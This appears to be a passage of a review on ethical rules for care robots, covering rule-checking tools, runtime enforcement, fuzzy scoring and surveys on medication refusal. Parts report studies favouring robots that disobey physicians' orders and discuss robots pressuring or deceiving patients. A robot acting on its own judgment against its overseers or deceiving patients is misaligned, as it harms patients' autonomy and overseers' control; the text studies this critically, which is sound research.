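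This objection is easy to make because the rule is written in plain words, whereas finding a similar fault in MedEthEx's learned conditions took some arithmetic with scores. With Townsend and colleagues' procedure, a carer or patient can spot such a fault, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

### Checking the rules against each other

A robot may need dozens of rules, written by people with different concerns, and reading them one at a time will not reveal every clash. Researchers have therefore developed a restricted language for SLEEC rules that is close to English but gives each rule an exact meaning. One rule is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated such rules into classical logic so that standard software can work out what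 the rules require. They add that the whole system still needs an ethical review.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built a tool that looks for four kinds of fault. Each check amounts to a search for a possible sequence of events:

1. Conflict: if a rule applies in some situation and no sequence obeys it along with all the others, the rules conflict.
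2. Redundancy: if no sequence breaks a rule while obeying the others, the rule adds nothing.
3. Insufficiency: if a sequence obeys every rule but still includes something people wanted to prevent, the rules have a gap.
4. Over-restriction: if no sequence that obeys the rules lets the robot do a necessary task, the rules forbid too much.

Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules across nine case studies. The systems included assistive-care robots, factory robots and drones that look for diseased trees. The tool helped to identify 62 faults in the rules, or about one for every four.

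The last two checks depend on lists that people write. One of Feng and colleagues' example rules requires a dressing robot to start dressing the patient within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. If they are open, the rule lapses without requiring the robot to close them. The tool can report that a patient might be left undressed only if somebody has listed this as something to prevent.

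The tool also compares the actions that rules require, not the reasons for them. Another of Townsend and colleagues' rules tells the robot to close the curtains while dressing the woman, unless she lives on the third floor or above, where presumably nobody can see in. The rule about opening the curtains at her request has no such exception. On the fourth floor, the robot could therefore dress her with the curtains open but refuse to open them if she asked while undressed. The two rules never require incompatible actions, so a check for conflicts would not flag them.

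### A fall and a fire

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give a small example of a conflict and its repair. It concerns a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are, in plain English:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
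- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Each rule is reasonable by itself, but the two can conflict. Suppose a woman falls at 10:00 and tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm sounds at 10:01. The first rule requires a call by 10:03, but the second forbids one until 10:04. If the alarm had sounded at 10:03 instead, the robot could have called after the ban ended and still met the new deadline of 10:05. A tester who tried only the later time would miss the conflict, which the software can find by searching the possible timings.

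Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The ban would then end at 10:01, leaving two minutes to make the call. This removes the contradiction, but it also shortens the ban after falls without a fire. If the woman has only slipped and wants to get up by herself, the robot must respect her refusal for only one minute. After that, no rule stops it from calling an ambulance. If the smoke alarm sounds just after she falls, the robot could still have to wait for most of a minute. It would be better to lift the ban whenever the smoke alarm sounds, and Calinescu and colleagues describe a priority of this kind when they discuss the robot's software. Either repair would pass the conflict checker, so people have to choose between them.

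The rule about falls also fails if the woman is unconscious, because she cannot agree to a call and the robot would treat her silence as a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues' revised rule bans the call only if she is responsive and does not agree. The robot must therefore also be able to ask whether she is all right and detect whether she answers.

Changing a deadline cannot resolve every conflict. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) discusses wearable sensors that monitor a patient's vital signs. One rule requires an alert to her caregiver if her risk is high. Another forbids it if she has asked for privacy and has not agreed to the alert. The rules conflict only when both conditions hold, and someone then has to decide which rule takes priority.

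Silva Junior and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such decisions and record their reasons. They would keep "hard" requirements such as safety fixed, but allow trade-offs between "soft" values such as autonomy and privacy. This division does not fit healthcare law well, because an adult with decision-making capacity has the right to refuse treatment, and that right is a hard requirement too.

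### Nine rules in a rehabilitation centre

Even if the rules are sound, the robot may not follow them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which a robot finishes its current task before dealing with an emergency. Software checked this design against the rules and found a case in which someone fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot called for help after five minutes instead of four.

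One safeguard is to add a separate program that monitors the robot while it works and intervenes when a rule applies. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built one for a humanoid robot in an imagined rehabilitation centre. The robot guides patients with diabetes through their exercises and brings their meals. Each patient's watch sends the robot data on heart rate, activity and glucose trends.

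The robot follows nine rules, which contain 23 clauses in total, counting defaults and exceptions. One rule lets it share a patient's medical data only if she has consented and the person asking is authorised. Another covers what it does at mealtimes if she is asleep. During training, it shows her the next exercise after a minute's rest, with three exceptions. If she did too few repetitions, it encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks her on a screen how she wants to continue. If the exercise has caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

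The separate program works in a loop. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules, such as "the user is not exercising". An enforcer determines what the rules require. An executor translates the result into tasks, which replace whatever the robot had planned. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the robot's software, staff can have a rule changed without anyone reprogramming the whole robot.

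De Sanctis and colleagues tested this arrangement with 750 random combinations of conditions, and the required action matched the expected one every time. The robot received its instructions an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and 104 milliseconds at most. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of this delay, and the surrounding software and the network took the rest. In a further 5,500 tests with artificial sets of up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets of around 300 clauses, a delay that hardly matters when the rules set deadlines in minutes.

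The perfect score is limited evidence because a test program supplied the conditions in place of real sensors and simulated the actions of the robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot. De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated only the training rule on a real humanoid robot, and that prototype did not yet handle time limits such as the minute's rest.

The expected answers also came from the rules themselves, so the test could not show whether the rules were good. One rule covers a patient who wants privacy in a room that is too warm. The robot is supposed to ask whether it may leave the door open, but under the last exception as printed, it does nothing if it has not asked, so it would never ask. The "not" is probably a slip, but a test based on the same wording could not reveal it.

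The training rule has a more serious problem. In De Sanctis and colleagues' logic, an exception takes effect only if all the earlier exceptions also apply. A patient who completes every repetition but hurts her knee therefore gets the next exercise a minute later. The exception for physical problems has no effect because the earlier exception, for doing too few repetitions, does not apply. Under Calinescu and colleagues' definition, the outermost exception that applies takes effect, so the robot would alert a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that their order helps distinguish low motivation from injury, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program. But a nurse who approved the rule in English might well have expected an alert about the knee.

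### How distressed is "highly distressed"?

The curtain rule contains two vague terms, "undressed" and "highly distressed". In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) use fuzzy logic to turn both into numbers. Dyoub and Lisi also used fuzzy logic to assess the risk of refusing medication.

To define "undressed", the woman gives each type of garment a score from 0 to 1 and sets a threshold. In one example, the threshold is 0.8, and a dress scores 1, a nightgown 0.8, trousers 0.5 and a shirt 0.4. She counts as dressed in a nightgown, or in a shirt and trousers, which add up to 0.9, but not in a shirt alone. Extra socks do not raise the total, because only the highest score within each type of garment counts. This lets her decide what being dressed means. However, the procedure as printed adds each distinct score only once, so if she gave shirts and trousers 0.5 each, wearing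 both would still score 0.5, and the robot would treat her as undressed.

For distress, the robot uses her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Fuzzy rules assign each combination a distress level of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high). For example, an old person with high readings on all three vital signs has high distress. A rule's weight is the lowest degree to which any of the four inputs fits it, and the overall score is a weighted average:

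distress = Σ (distress level in the rule × weight of the rule) ÷ Σ (weight of the rule)

When the woman is undressed, the robot opens the curtains if her score is above 0.6, despite some loss of privacy, and otherwise leaves them closed. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, her score is 0.635, so the robot opens them.

They choose 0.6 because they say that high distress predominates above it. Their formula does not support this. If only medium and high rules apply, a score of 0.635 means that the medium rules have 55% of the weight and the high rules 45%:

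(0.5 × 0.55) + (0.8 × 0.45) = 0.635

High distress would predominate only above 0.65, so the robot would leave the curtains closed. A difference of 0.05 in a number the woman never sees therefore determines whether the robot puts her wishes or her privacy first.

The readings are also unreliable evidence of distress, because a fever or a walk to the bathroom can raise her heart rate, and some blood-pressure drugs keep it low even when she is frightened. Assadi and Inverardi present a method and a worked example, but no trial on people. Asking her whether she minds being seen would avoid most of these calculations.

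### What the robot has to notice

Sensing errors affect every rule that has a condition. If the rehabilitation robot has wrongly recorded that a patient consented, it will follow its rule and still share her medical data with someone she did not want to have it.

Consent also changes over time. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a person may need to renew consent only every few days or weeks, whereas a robot processes its sensor readings in fractions of a second. Designers must decide how long consent remains valid and what cancels it. If a woman agrees on Monday to let the robot dress her but pushes its arm away on Wednesday, the robot should not treat Monday's answer as permission to continue.

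The revised rule about falls distinguishes a person who refuses help from one who cannot answer, but not from one who answers without understanding. A man who has hit his head may clearly say "leave me alone". Because he is responsive and does not agree, the robot must not call for the next minute, although he may lack the capacity to refuse. This is a concern for a robot designed for people with cognitive impairments. Designers could add an exception for suspected head injuries, but the robot would then have to recognise them.

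### Situations nobody listed

Townsend and colleagues do not claim that their procedure produces a complete set of rules. They cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances. A rule that listed every possible exception would also be too long to learn or use.

The enforcement program cannot detect missing rules. De Sanctis and colleagues classify the robot's state as "ethics-respectful" when no rule applies, assuming that the rules are complete. If they are incomplete, the robot may be in what they call an "ethics-disregarding" state. In both cases, the program detects only that no rule applies.

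An unforeseen situation can also trigger the wrong rule. If a patient stops halfway through her exercises because of a bereavement, the robot encourages her to finish because she has done too few repetitions. Staff could add an exception afterwards fairly easily because the rules are separate, but that would be too late to help her.

Calinescu and colleagues conclude from such limits that the people involved should stop the project if they cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities. They count stopping as a good outcome of the process. A hospital might decide, for example, that a robot unable to tell grief from tiredness should not supervise exercises alone.

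### When the people writing the rules disagree

Townsend and colleagues expect some disagreements to remain after discussion. They argue that consulting people gives the rules legitimacy, and that identifying exactly where people disagree is still useful. But a robot cannot leave a rule undecided as a committee can. If half the group would open the curtains and half would not, the robot will still either open them or leave them closed when the woman asks.

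De Sanctis and colleagues' work shows how informally researchers may settle such questions. They wrote the nine rules themselves and revised them after interviewing four academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules. One expert thought the consent exception in the data-sharing rule reflected a legal requirement rather than patient autonomy, while two thought it protected autonomy. The researchers adopted the first expert's view. Their choice affected only how the rule was described, because the robot would withhold the data either way.

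Other choices affect patients directly. If a patient asks for food between meals and her glucose is not low, the robot explains why she cannot eat yet. De Sanctis and colleagues list reduced autonomy and dignity among the costs of this rule. A dietitian might accept those costs, but a patient might object that an adult can decide for herself whether to have a biscuit. De Sanctis and colleagues do not report asking any patients for their views.

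## What do people think a care robot should do, and do they agree?

A patient who wants a biscuit between meals probably has a view on the rule that makes her wait, and researchers could ask her about it. Some researchers would go further and choose a robot's rules by survey. They would describe a conflict, list the robot's possible responses, and program it with the ones most people accept.

### Annie and her medicine

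Robohub's *Survey* (2016) tried this idea on its readers. Annie, an elderly woman, lives at home with an advanced robot whose main duty is to keep her safe and well. When she refuses her medication, the robot has to weigh her health against her privacy and her right to decide for herself. *Survey* argued that neither moral theories nor machine learning had produced satisfactory rules for such a robot. It also criticized the dominance of academics, engineers and lawmakers in the debate, and sought the views of patients, families, carers and health professionals.

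The results they later published come from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small tasks for pay. Of the 304 people who finished the questionnaire, the researchers kept 223, all apparently in the United States. They dropped anyone who failed a control question or whose internet address was foreign or duplicated.

Respondents saw two lists, each with six things the robot could do. One list concerned Annie's privacy and included recording her refusal, telling someone she trusts and telling her doctor. The other concerned her autonomy and ranged from accepting her decision or asking again to limiting her movements and physically restraining her. Respondents ranked the actions in each list by how much they intruded on her. They then marked which actions were permissible if going without the medicine would give her a particular illness. The eight illnesses were all nonfatal,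 with published "disability weights" from 0.003 to 0.778, on a scale where 0 means full health and 1 is equivalent to death.

To measure agreement on the rankings, the researchers used Kendall's W:

W = 12S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of respondents, n is the number of actions, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each action's rank total and the average rank total. W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. W was 0.64 for autonomy but only 0.37 for privacy. With this many respondents, W is almost the same as the average correlation between two people's rankings, so two people would often disagree about which breach of Annie's privacy was worse.

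The respondents agreed more about what the robot may do. For about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness, over three quarters gave the same answer. The researchers drew five rules from these results:

1. Always ask Annie again.
2. Never physically restrain her.
3. If she risks acute schizophrenia, always do something.
4. If she risks one of the most severe illnesses, record her refusal and tell her doctor, someone she trusts, or both.
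5. If the illness is less severe, never restrict her autonomy.

The survey's designers wanted to find rules that almost everyone accepts. Three quarters is well short of that, especially since the more popular answer to a yes-or-no question always gets at least half. People agreed that the robot should not tie Annie up, but few engineers would have doubted that. They disagreed where engineers most need help, over whether the robot could restrict Annie's autonomy to prevent the gravest illnesses and whether it could tell anyone about a refusal that risked only a minor illness.

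The first rule does add something, because respondents did not think that asking again violated Annie's autonomy, whereas MedEthEx, the Andersons' advisory program, scores every further attempt at −1. The rule about schizophrenia is less convincing. In the story, Annie will have an episode if she goes without the medicine, so she may be lucid when she refuses it. Respondents knew how bad the illness would be but not whether she had the capacity to decide, and a severe illness does not take away a patient's right to refuse.

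The researchers claim that a survey makes a robot's rules more transparent and legitimate. They are right about transparency, because anyone can read the five rules and object to them, which is impossible with a neural network trained on thousands of cases. The SLEEC rules have the same advantage without a survey. Legitimacy is supposed to come from giving the people affected a say, much as social norms emerge from what a group will accept. But the respondents had a median age of 34 and few of them worked in health care, so any legitimacy their answers have does not come from the patients and carers the researchers originally wanted to consult.

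### A lift, a whisky and a plate of junk food

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, has surveyed people about two other conflicts. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a pilot study in which a robot carrying mail needs a lift that somebody else is using or waiting for. The study's twelve versions vary whether the person is using the lift or waiting for it, whether they are empty-handed, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair, and whether the mail is urgent. Respondents ranked four things the robot could do: yield, stand there and do nothing, tell the person to get out, or explain that it was on an urgent errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry.

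When the mail was urgent, respondents thought it most appropriate for the robot to talk to the person and least appropriate for it to do nothing. When it was not urgent, they wanted the robot to yield and thought refusing was the worst response. Neither result depended on who the person was. The researchers then trained a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, on these answers. They rewarded its learning program most for choosing the highest-ranked response and penalised it most for choosing the lowest, until it chose the highest-ranked one every time.

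The PR2 learned the preferences of only eight participants. Their preference for talking is still plausible, since the robot cannot see whether someone is in a hurry. Talking would suit the robot carrying blood samples when it meets a porter and a patient in a narrow corridor. But if the porter says he is in a hurry too, the robot still has to decide who goes first.

The initiative's larger poll, on robots in people's homes, drew 325 responses. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) presents the two cases. Emma, who is 68 and an alcoholic, can no longer fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink. Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke and asks for junk food.

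Over three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but under half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of the people who thought Emma's or Jack's own robot should always obey thought somebody else's robot never should. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, respondents split evenly. Some of them must have let ownership change their answers while believing it should not.

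Ownership is a poor guide to what patients are entitled to. A hospital owns its beds, but a competent patient may still get up and go home. Emma's case is different because she is asking for help, and a nurse who must respect a patient's refusal does not have to fetch a patient whisky. Respondents may have used ownership to infer whom the robot was meant to serve, which is a reasonable question. If so, a better poll would have asked that directly, because a daughter can buy a robot for her mother and intend it to follow her mother's orders.

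Some comments on the poll were more useful than the percentages. One respondent suggested the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to "go through the programming together". Respondents in both studies seem to have volunteered, and Robohub does not explain how the initiative found them. People who volunteer for a poll on robot ethics probably like robots, or worry about them, more than most patients do.

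### A robot that medicates by force

Psychologists in Finland have studied a harsher case in more depth, a doctor's order to medicate an unwilling patient. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, reports interviews with 30 people and four main experiments. The abstract gives 2,150 participants for the experiments, but the samples they analysed add up to about 1,880.

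The experiments were vignette studies set in 2035. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse, Lena, that the patient must take it, but Lena knows it is not absolutely necessary. Lena is an experienced human nurse in half of the stories and an advanced robot in the other half. She either forces the patient to take the medicine or defies the physician and leaves the patient alone. Each participant read one version and rated Lena's conduct on ten items, such as whether it was morally right, necessary, inhumane or respectful of the patient's rights. The average of the ten gave a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning greater approval.

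In all four experiments, participants judged forced medication more harshly when a robot did it. When Lena respected the refusal, they generally rated robot and human about equally. The table gives the gap in approval between a human and a robot who used force. The last column gives the effect size, partial η², for the interaction between type of nurse and use of force. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings, after allowing for the other factors, that comes from the gap between robot and human changing with the use of force.

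| Participants | What else varied | Human's lead over the robot when both used force | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 981 people online | Lena's competence | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent | 0.02 |
| 267 visitors to a library in Helsinki | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if not | 0.03 |
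| 500 people online | Whether the chief physician was human or an AI | 1.44 as printed, probably about 0.7 | 0.06 |

The gap printed for the last experiment looks too large to match its test statistic. It is probably the sum of the gaps under the human physician and the AI, and the average of the two would be similar to the gaps in the other experiments.

These effects are modest. Whether force was used mattered more than who used it, and accounted for 17% of the variation in the last experiment. A hospital should therefore not conclude that the public accepts forced medication as long as a human gives it.

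Laakasuo and colleagues varied the extra details to test other explanations. A robot whose colleagues praised its precision still scored lower than an equally competent human when it used force, so the gap does not seem to arise because people expect robots to be clumsy. The gap also remained whether the patient lived or died, which suggests it does not arise because people think force by a robot leads to worse results. Replacing the physician with an AI did not make the robot's use of force look any worse, so people did not seem to be objecting to a ward with no human left in the chain of command. Participants approved most of a robot nurse that defied an AI physician.

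### Why force by a robot seems worse

Laakasuo and colleagues sent an anthropologist to nine residential homes in southern Finland to read 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, a story in which a robot forcibly medicated a patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Residents who needed the most care reacted slightly less strongly, and a few of them supposed they "would get used to anything".

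When the interviewer asked about a human nurse instead, the residents disagreed. Some thought this was worse, because a human would knowingly violate the patient's wishes. Many others said a human could at least explain the decision, and a 73-year-old woman pointed out that a nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. These residents saw the robot as cold and impossible to negotiate with.

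If this is the reason, a robot that could explain the order and fetch the doctor might seem less objectionable, but the experiments do not test that. The stories may also have made the robot seem colder than necessary, because the human Lena "decides" that it is better to use force while the robot "calculates" it. Testing a story that uses "decides" for both would show how much of the gap came from the wording.

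Two other details limit how far the results apply to ordinary wards. The patient is already in involuntary treatment, where the law sometimes lets doctors treat without consent, and the medicine is not essential. Participants might have accepted force more readily if the patient would otherwise have died, or less readily if she had been a competent adult on a general ward.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of principles such as patient autonomy. But in every story, the nurse who disobeys also avoids forcing medication on the patient, so the experiments cannot separate approval of disobedience from disapproval of force, as the researchers acknowledge. A story in which the doctor tells the robot to respect the patient's refusal, but the robot medicates the patient anyway, would separate the two. It is hard to imagine anyone approving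 of the robot's disobedience in that case.

The finding is relevant to Slavkovik and colleagues' override rule, which could let a doctor argue a robot into sedating a woman who has refused. These participants would probably disapprove of a robot that sedated her, even on a doctor's orders.

### A robot that won't take no for an answer

Few designers would build a robot that forces tablets into people's mouths, but one that insists is more likely. *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) adapted the Finnish story to study this kind of robot. The patient, Mrs M., lives at home, has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena, a nurse or a robot, tells her either that taking the medicine would benefit her immunity and stamina or that going without would harm them. Without touching her, Lena then either says that she respects the decision or says that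 she does not accept it and that Mrs M. will have to take the medicine.

The 524 participants were mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, and the researchers recruited them through social networks and acquaintances. These are the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, combining the human and the robot:

| Rating of Lena | Respects the refusal | Does not accept it | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
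| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

Participants thought it more acceptable to respect the refusal, and they rated the agent who respected it as much warmer. But they rated the agent who overrode it as slightly more competent and trustworthy. They trusted that agent even more when the agent had talked about the benefits of the medicine instead of the harm of going without it.

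A designer who wanted patients to like the robot would therefore have it accept the refusal, while one who wanted them to trust it might have it insist. The differences in competence and trust scores are only about a quarter to a third of a point, so they are a weak reason to build a more insistent robot and a better reason to distrust any study that treats trust as moral approval. Even the agent who overrode Mrs M. scored above the midpoint for moral acceptance, although the law would let her refuse.

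Unlike Laakasuo and colleagues, Soares and colleagues found no significant difference in moral acceptance between the human and the robot, whatever Lena said, although they had expected a difference. Participants rated the human as warmer (4.28 against 3.98) and more responsible for what she did. Perhaps people object to a machine using physical force but mind much less whether a human or a machine is speaking. The studies also differ in language, the patient's state of mind and the items that make up the score, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that varied only force.

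### Residents, carers and the walk back from therapy

Annie and Mrs M. are fictional, and most of the people who judged them did not need a care robot. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, went to a Swiss nursing home to plan a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions, walk them there and hand them over to the therapist. They consulted five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, participants chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks and explained their choices. Some also joined focus groups, and residents in one group watched a real robot demonstrate possible interactions.

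Suppose a resident tells the robot that she does not want to go to therapy. Every group thought her decision should stand, but all except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting it. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide." A therapist explained that staff usually try at least twice, then judge whether another sentence or two might work. The therapist doubted that a robot could pick up such nuances.

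Residents and caregivers disagreed, however, about the walk back. Some residents preferred to return to their rooms alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot too much. Caregivers objected that some residents cannot judge the danger and might fall or get lost, and one said that in such a case "safety comes first". Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate with the resident, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff, who can step in. This is sensible if a caregiver is free to come, but if nobody is, a confused resident may be in danger before anyone reads the message.

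Earlier research that Zhong and Schmiedel review shows a similar pattern. In Draper and Sorell's international focus groups, older people and their carers put autonomy ahead of other values except where safety was at risk. Kim and colleagues gave caregivers and medical staff two dilemmas. The two groups made similar decisions about an older person who ignored a robot's reminders to take medication, but disagreed about a camera that could detect falls in the bathroom. Medical staff wanted to respect a request to stop filming, while caregivers thought they needed to watch to do their job.

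The Swiss findings come from 23 people in one home, too few to show what residents in general want. But they include people's reasons for their preferences, which percentages would not show. For example, a designer who knows that a resident wants to walk back alone to avoid burdening the robot can have the robot offer its company in a way that is easy to accept.

### From what people accept to what is right

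People may answer the Annie survey differently because some of them have overlooked something, such as the possibility that Annie is lucid. Widely varying answers would therefore not show that ethical behaviour is "a matter of opinion", contrary to what the survey's designers wrote when they launched it. Agreement does not show that an answer is correct either. Even if 95% of respondents had approved of restraining Annie, a robot would still wrong her by tying her to her chair if she were competent.

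The studies contain evidence that people's ratings depend on the wrong things. Participants in Laakasuo and colleagues' second experiment rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher when she forced the medicine on the patient than when she defied the order, although her competence had no bearing on the patient's rights. They may have reasoned that a bad nurse should not trust her own judgement, which is reasonable when she is choosing a dose but odd when the patient is refusing. Ratings also fell if the patient died of a sudden illness the next day. Some participants may have taken the death as a sign that the decision had been risky, but the nurse could not have known about it when she decided. In the Open Roboethics poll, opinions changed depending on who owned the robot.

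Ethicists have biases too, and the scores in MedEthEx rest on the views of very few people. A survey can expose an assumption that such a small group shares, but designers should look for the reason behind a surprising result. The finding that people do not mind a repeated request is useful because it prompts a designer to ask whether the Andersons were right to count every repetition as an intrusion, but it would not justify a robot in asking a dying man the same question every hour.

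It also matters who was asked. The average age of participants in the four Finnish experiments ranged from 29 to 42. Only 11.5% of those in Soares and colleagues' study had ever needed healthcare assistance themselves, while 44% had provided it at home. The Finnish and Swiss interviews included 35 care-home residents in total. The researchers in these studies never asked patients about a refusal they had just made. Healthy adults may misjudge what it is like to be ill. Dependence itself also seems to change what people say they will put up with, since some Finnish residents expected to get used to anything, but their resignation does not justify treating them worse.

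Judging a robot in a story is also different from living with one. Robohub cites a survey of 27 European countries in which over half of respondents wanted to ban robots from providing care. The designers of the Annie survey later noted that people who have dealt with actual care robots are generally positive about them. The designers expect more agreement when researchers ask about a particular robot in a particular place, because respondents to a short story fill in the missing details themselves. One person imagines Annie as confused, another imagines her as stubborn, and they disagree about the robot as a result. More detail would remove that kind of disagreement, but a resident who wants to walk alone would still disagree with a caregiver who is afraid she will fall.

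Surveys are most useful where several rules would be acceptable. Law and ethics don't settle whether a robot should remind a patient twice or three times, or whether it should speak first when it meets someone at a lift, so a designer may as well choose what people prefer. A hospital can also learn from surveys that patients will hate a robot it is about to buy. Hutler and colleagues give surveys roughly this role when they ask researchers to study what people need and value before democratic institutions decide. Surveys should not decide whether a patient may refuse treatment, because that right protects her even when most people would like to overrule her. Surveys about whether a robot may deceive an older adult call for the same caution.

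On many of the questions about Annie, her own opinion counts most. The survey's designers came close to this view when they suggested that users might need to tune their robots if the public could not agree. So did the respondent who wanted patient and doctor to program the robot together. A nurse could ask Annie, on a day when she is well, how often the robot may repeat itself and whom it may tell. Her answers would be better evidence of what she wants than those of 223 strangers, but they would not cover a day when she is delirious and refuses everything unless the nurse had also asked about that.

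## How far may a robot go in correcting, persuading or deceiving someone?

Annie could tell a nurse how often the robot may repeat itself, but a robot can also influence someone who refuses in other ways. Even a robot that can only talk can tell her that she is mistaken, try to change her mind, intervene in a quarrel between her and her carer, or say something untrue to keep her calm.

### Correcting a memory

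Correction seems the mildest of the three because a true statement helps a person decide, but the robot may be wrong. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video filmed from the point of view of a user who comes home from a mindfulness session and asks a family healthcare robot to record it. The robot does so, then announces that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication. The user remembers the medication being due at 5 p.m. Participants said when they would take it in the user's place.

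Each participant saw one of four versions. In two versions, a sociable robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and gestured as it spoke. In the other two, the robot gave only the necessary information. When the user questioned the time, the robot either repeated it without clarification or explained it using its records, mentioning an iPad and a shared family account.

The robot's time won by 113 votes to 53, and ten people chose neither. Sociability and explanation had no significant effect on this choice or on trust in the robot. The choice did vary with what participants thought had caused the mismatch:

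| Most likely cause, according to the participant | Participants | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 87% |
| A clock change, such as daylight saving | 16 | 63% |
| A fault in the robot | 35 | 46% |
| Someone else changed the robot's information | 35 | 34% |

The robot's explanation changed whom people blamed for the mismatch. Without it, half of them blamed the user and 5% suspected that someone else had changed the schedule. With it, 22% blamed the user and 35% suspected someone else. As one would expect from this shift, fewer people obeyed the robot after an explanation (59%, compared with 69% without one), but the difference is too small to rule out chance in a study of this size. Participants also chose a time before they explained the mismatch, so some may have picked their own explanation to suit their choice.

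Wang and colleagues conclude that people tend to trust such robots too much. Most participants followed the robot, but this is weak evidence of excessive trust, since nobody in the study knew which time was right and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. Participants were judging someone else's memory, and people may defend their own more stubbornly. Nearly half of those who suspected a fault in the robot still followed it, which is more worrying.

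The man who is sure he has not had his heart tablet needs to know the robot's evidence. If the robot tells him that the compartment opened at eight, he can reply that he dropped the tablet. But if it tells him that he took the tablet, he may believe it, even though the sensor only recorded the compartment opening. Wang and colleagues also warn that an abusive partner could alter a robot's settings to harm someone. A robot that confidently corrected the victim would then help make her doubt an accurate memory.

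### When the machine has the facts right

Hoorn (2015), in *Machine medical ethics*, considers a deluded patient with Alzheimer's disease and a robot with correct medical information, and asks why anyone should follow the robot's advice. He argues that being human cannot be the basis for trust here, because the human is mistaken. He does not think truth settles the matter either, because people can verify a claim only by relying on principles they have already accepted, and they observe the world through biased senses and flawed instruments.

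In Hoorn's pragmatic view, people call an agent good if it delivers what they need, and trustworthy if it does so regularly and predictably. Engineers can make a computer more predictable than a person with Alzheimer's, so in that sense the computer may be morally "better". Hoorn adds that this ignores degrees of liability, and offers a test people can use to examine their own sense of responsibility when they rank the four principles of medical ethics differently.

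The argument gives a reason to believe a reliable machine about facts, but it doesn't cover what the machine may do with them. Suppose a woman with Alzheimer's says she must fetch her daughter from school, and the robot's records show that the daughter is 52. Telling her so would be accurate, but it might frighten her without relieving her worry that someone she loves is waiting. She may also be wrong about the year and still be able to decide that she doesn't want a bath. Predictability is also weak evidence that a robot acts well, since a robot with the wrong dose in its schedule will announce that dose every morning.

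### Reasons, pressure and nudges

Patients also refuse care when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose a woman refuses a tablet and a robot tells her that it lowers her risk of a stroke. The robot has given her a reason, because she can assess what it said and reject it. It is putting pressure on her if it makes refusing unpleasant, even if its reason is good.

Human carers persuade and deceive the people they look after. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) cites research in Norwegian nursing homes that identified five kinds of "informal restraint". Carers diverted residents' attention, told white lies, used persuasion and interpersonal pressure, made offers, and threatened residents, for example with being sent back to their rooms. Some also seated residents in chairs too deep and low to get out of. A robot could do all of this, apart from the seating,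 by talking or showing pictures.

Offers and threats can sound alike. A robot might tell a man that he may sit in the garden once he has done his exercises. This is an offer if time in the garden is an extra, but a threat if he is already free to go there, because the robot would be taking that freedom away. Its designers therefore have to know what he is entitled to before they write the sentence.

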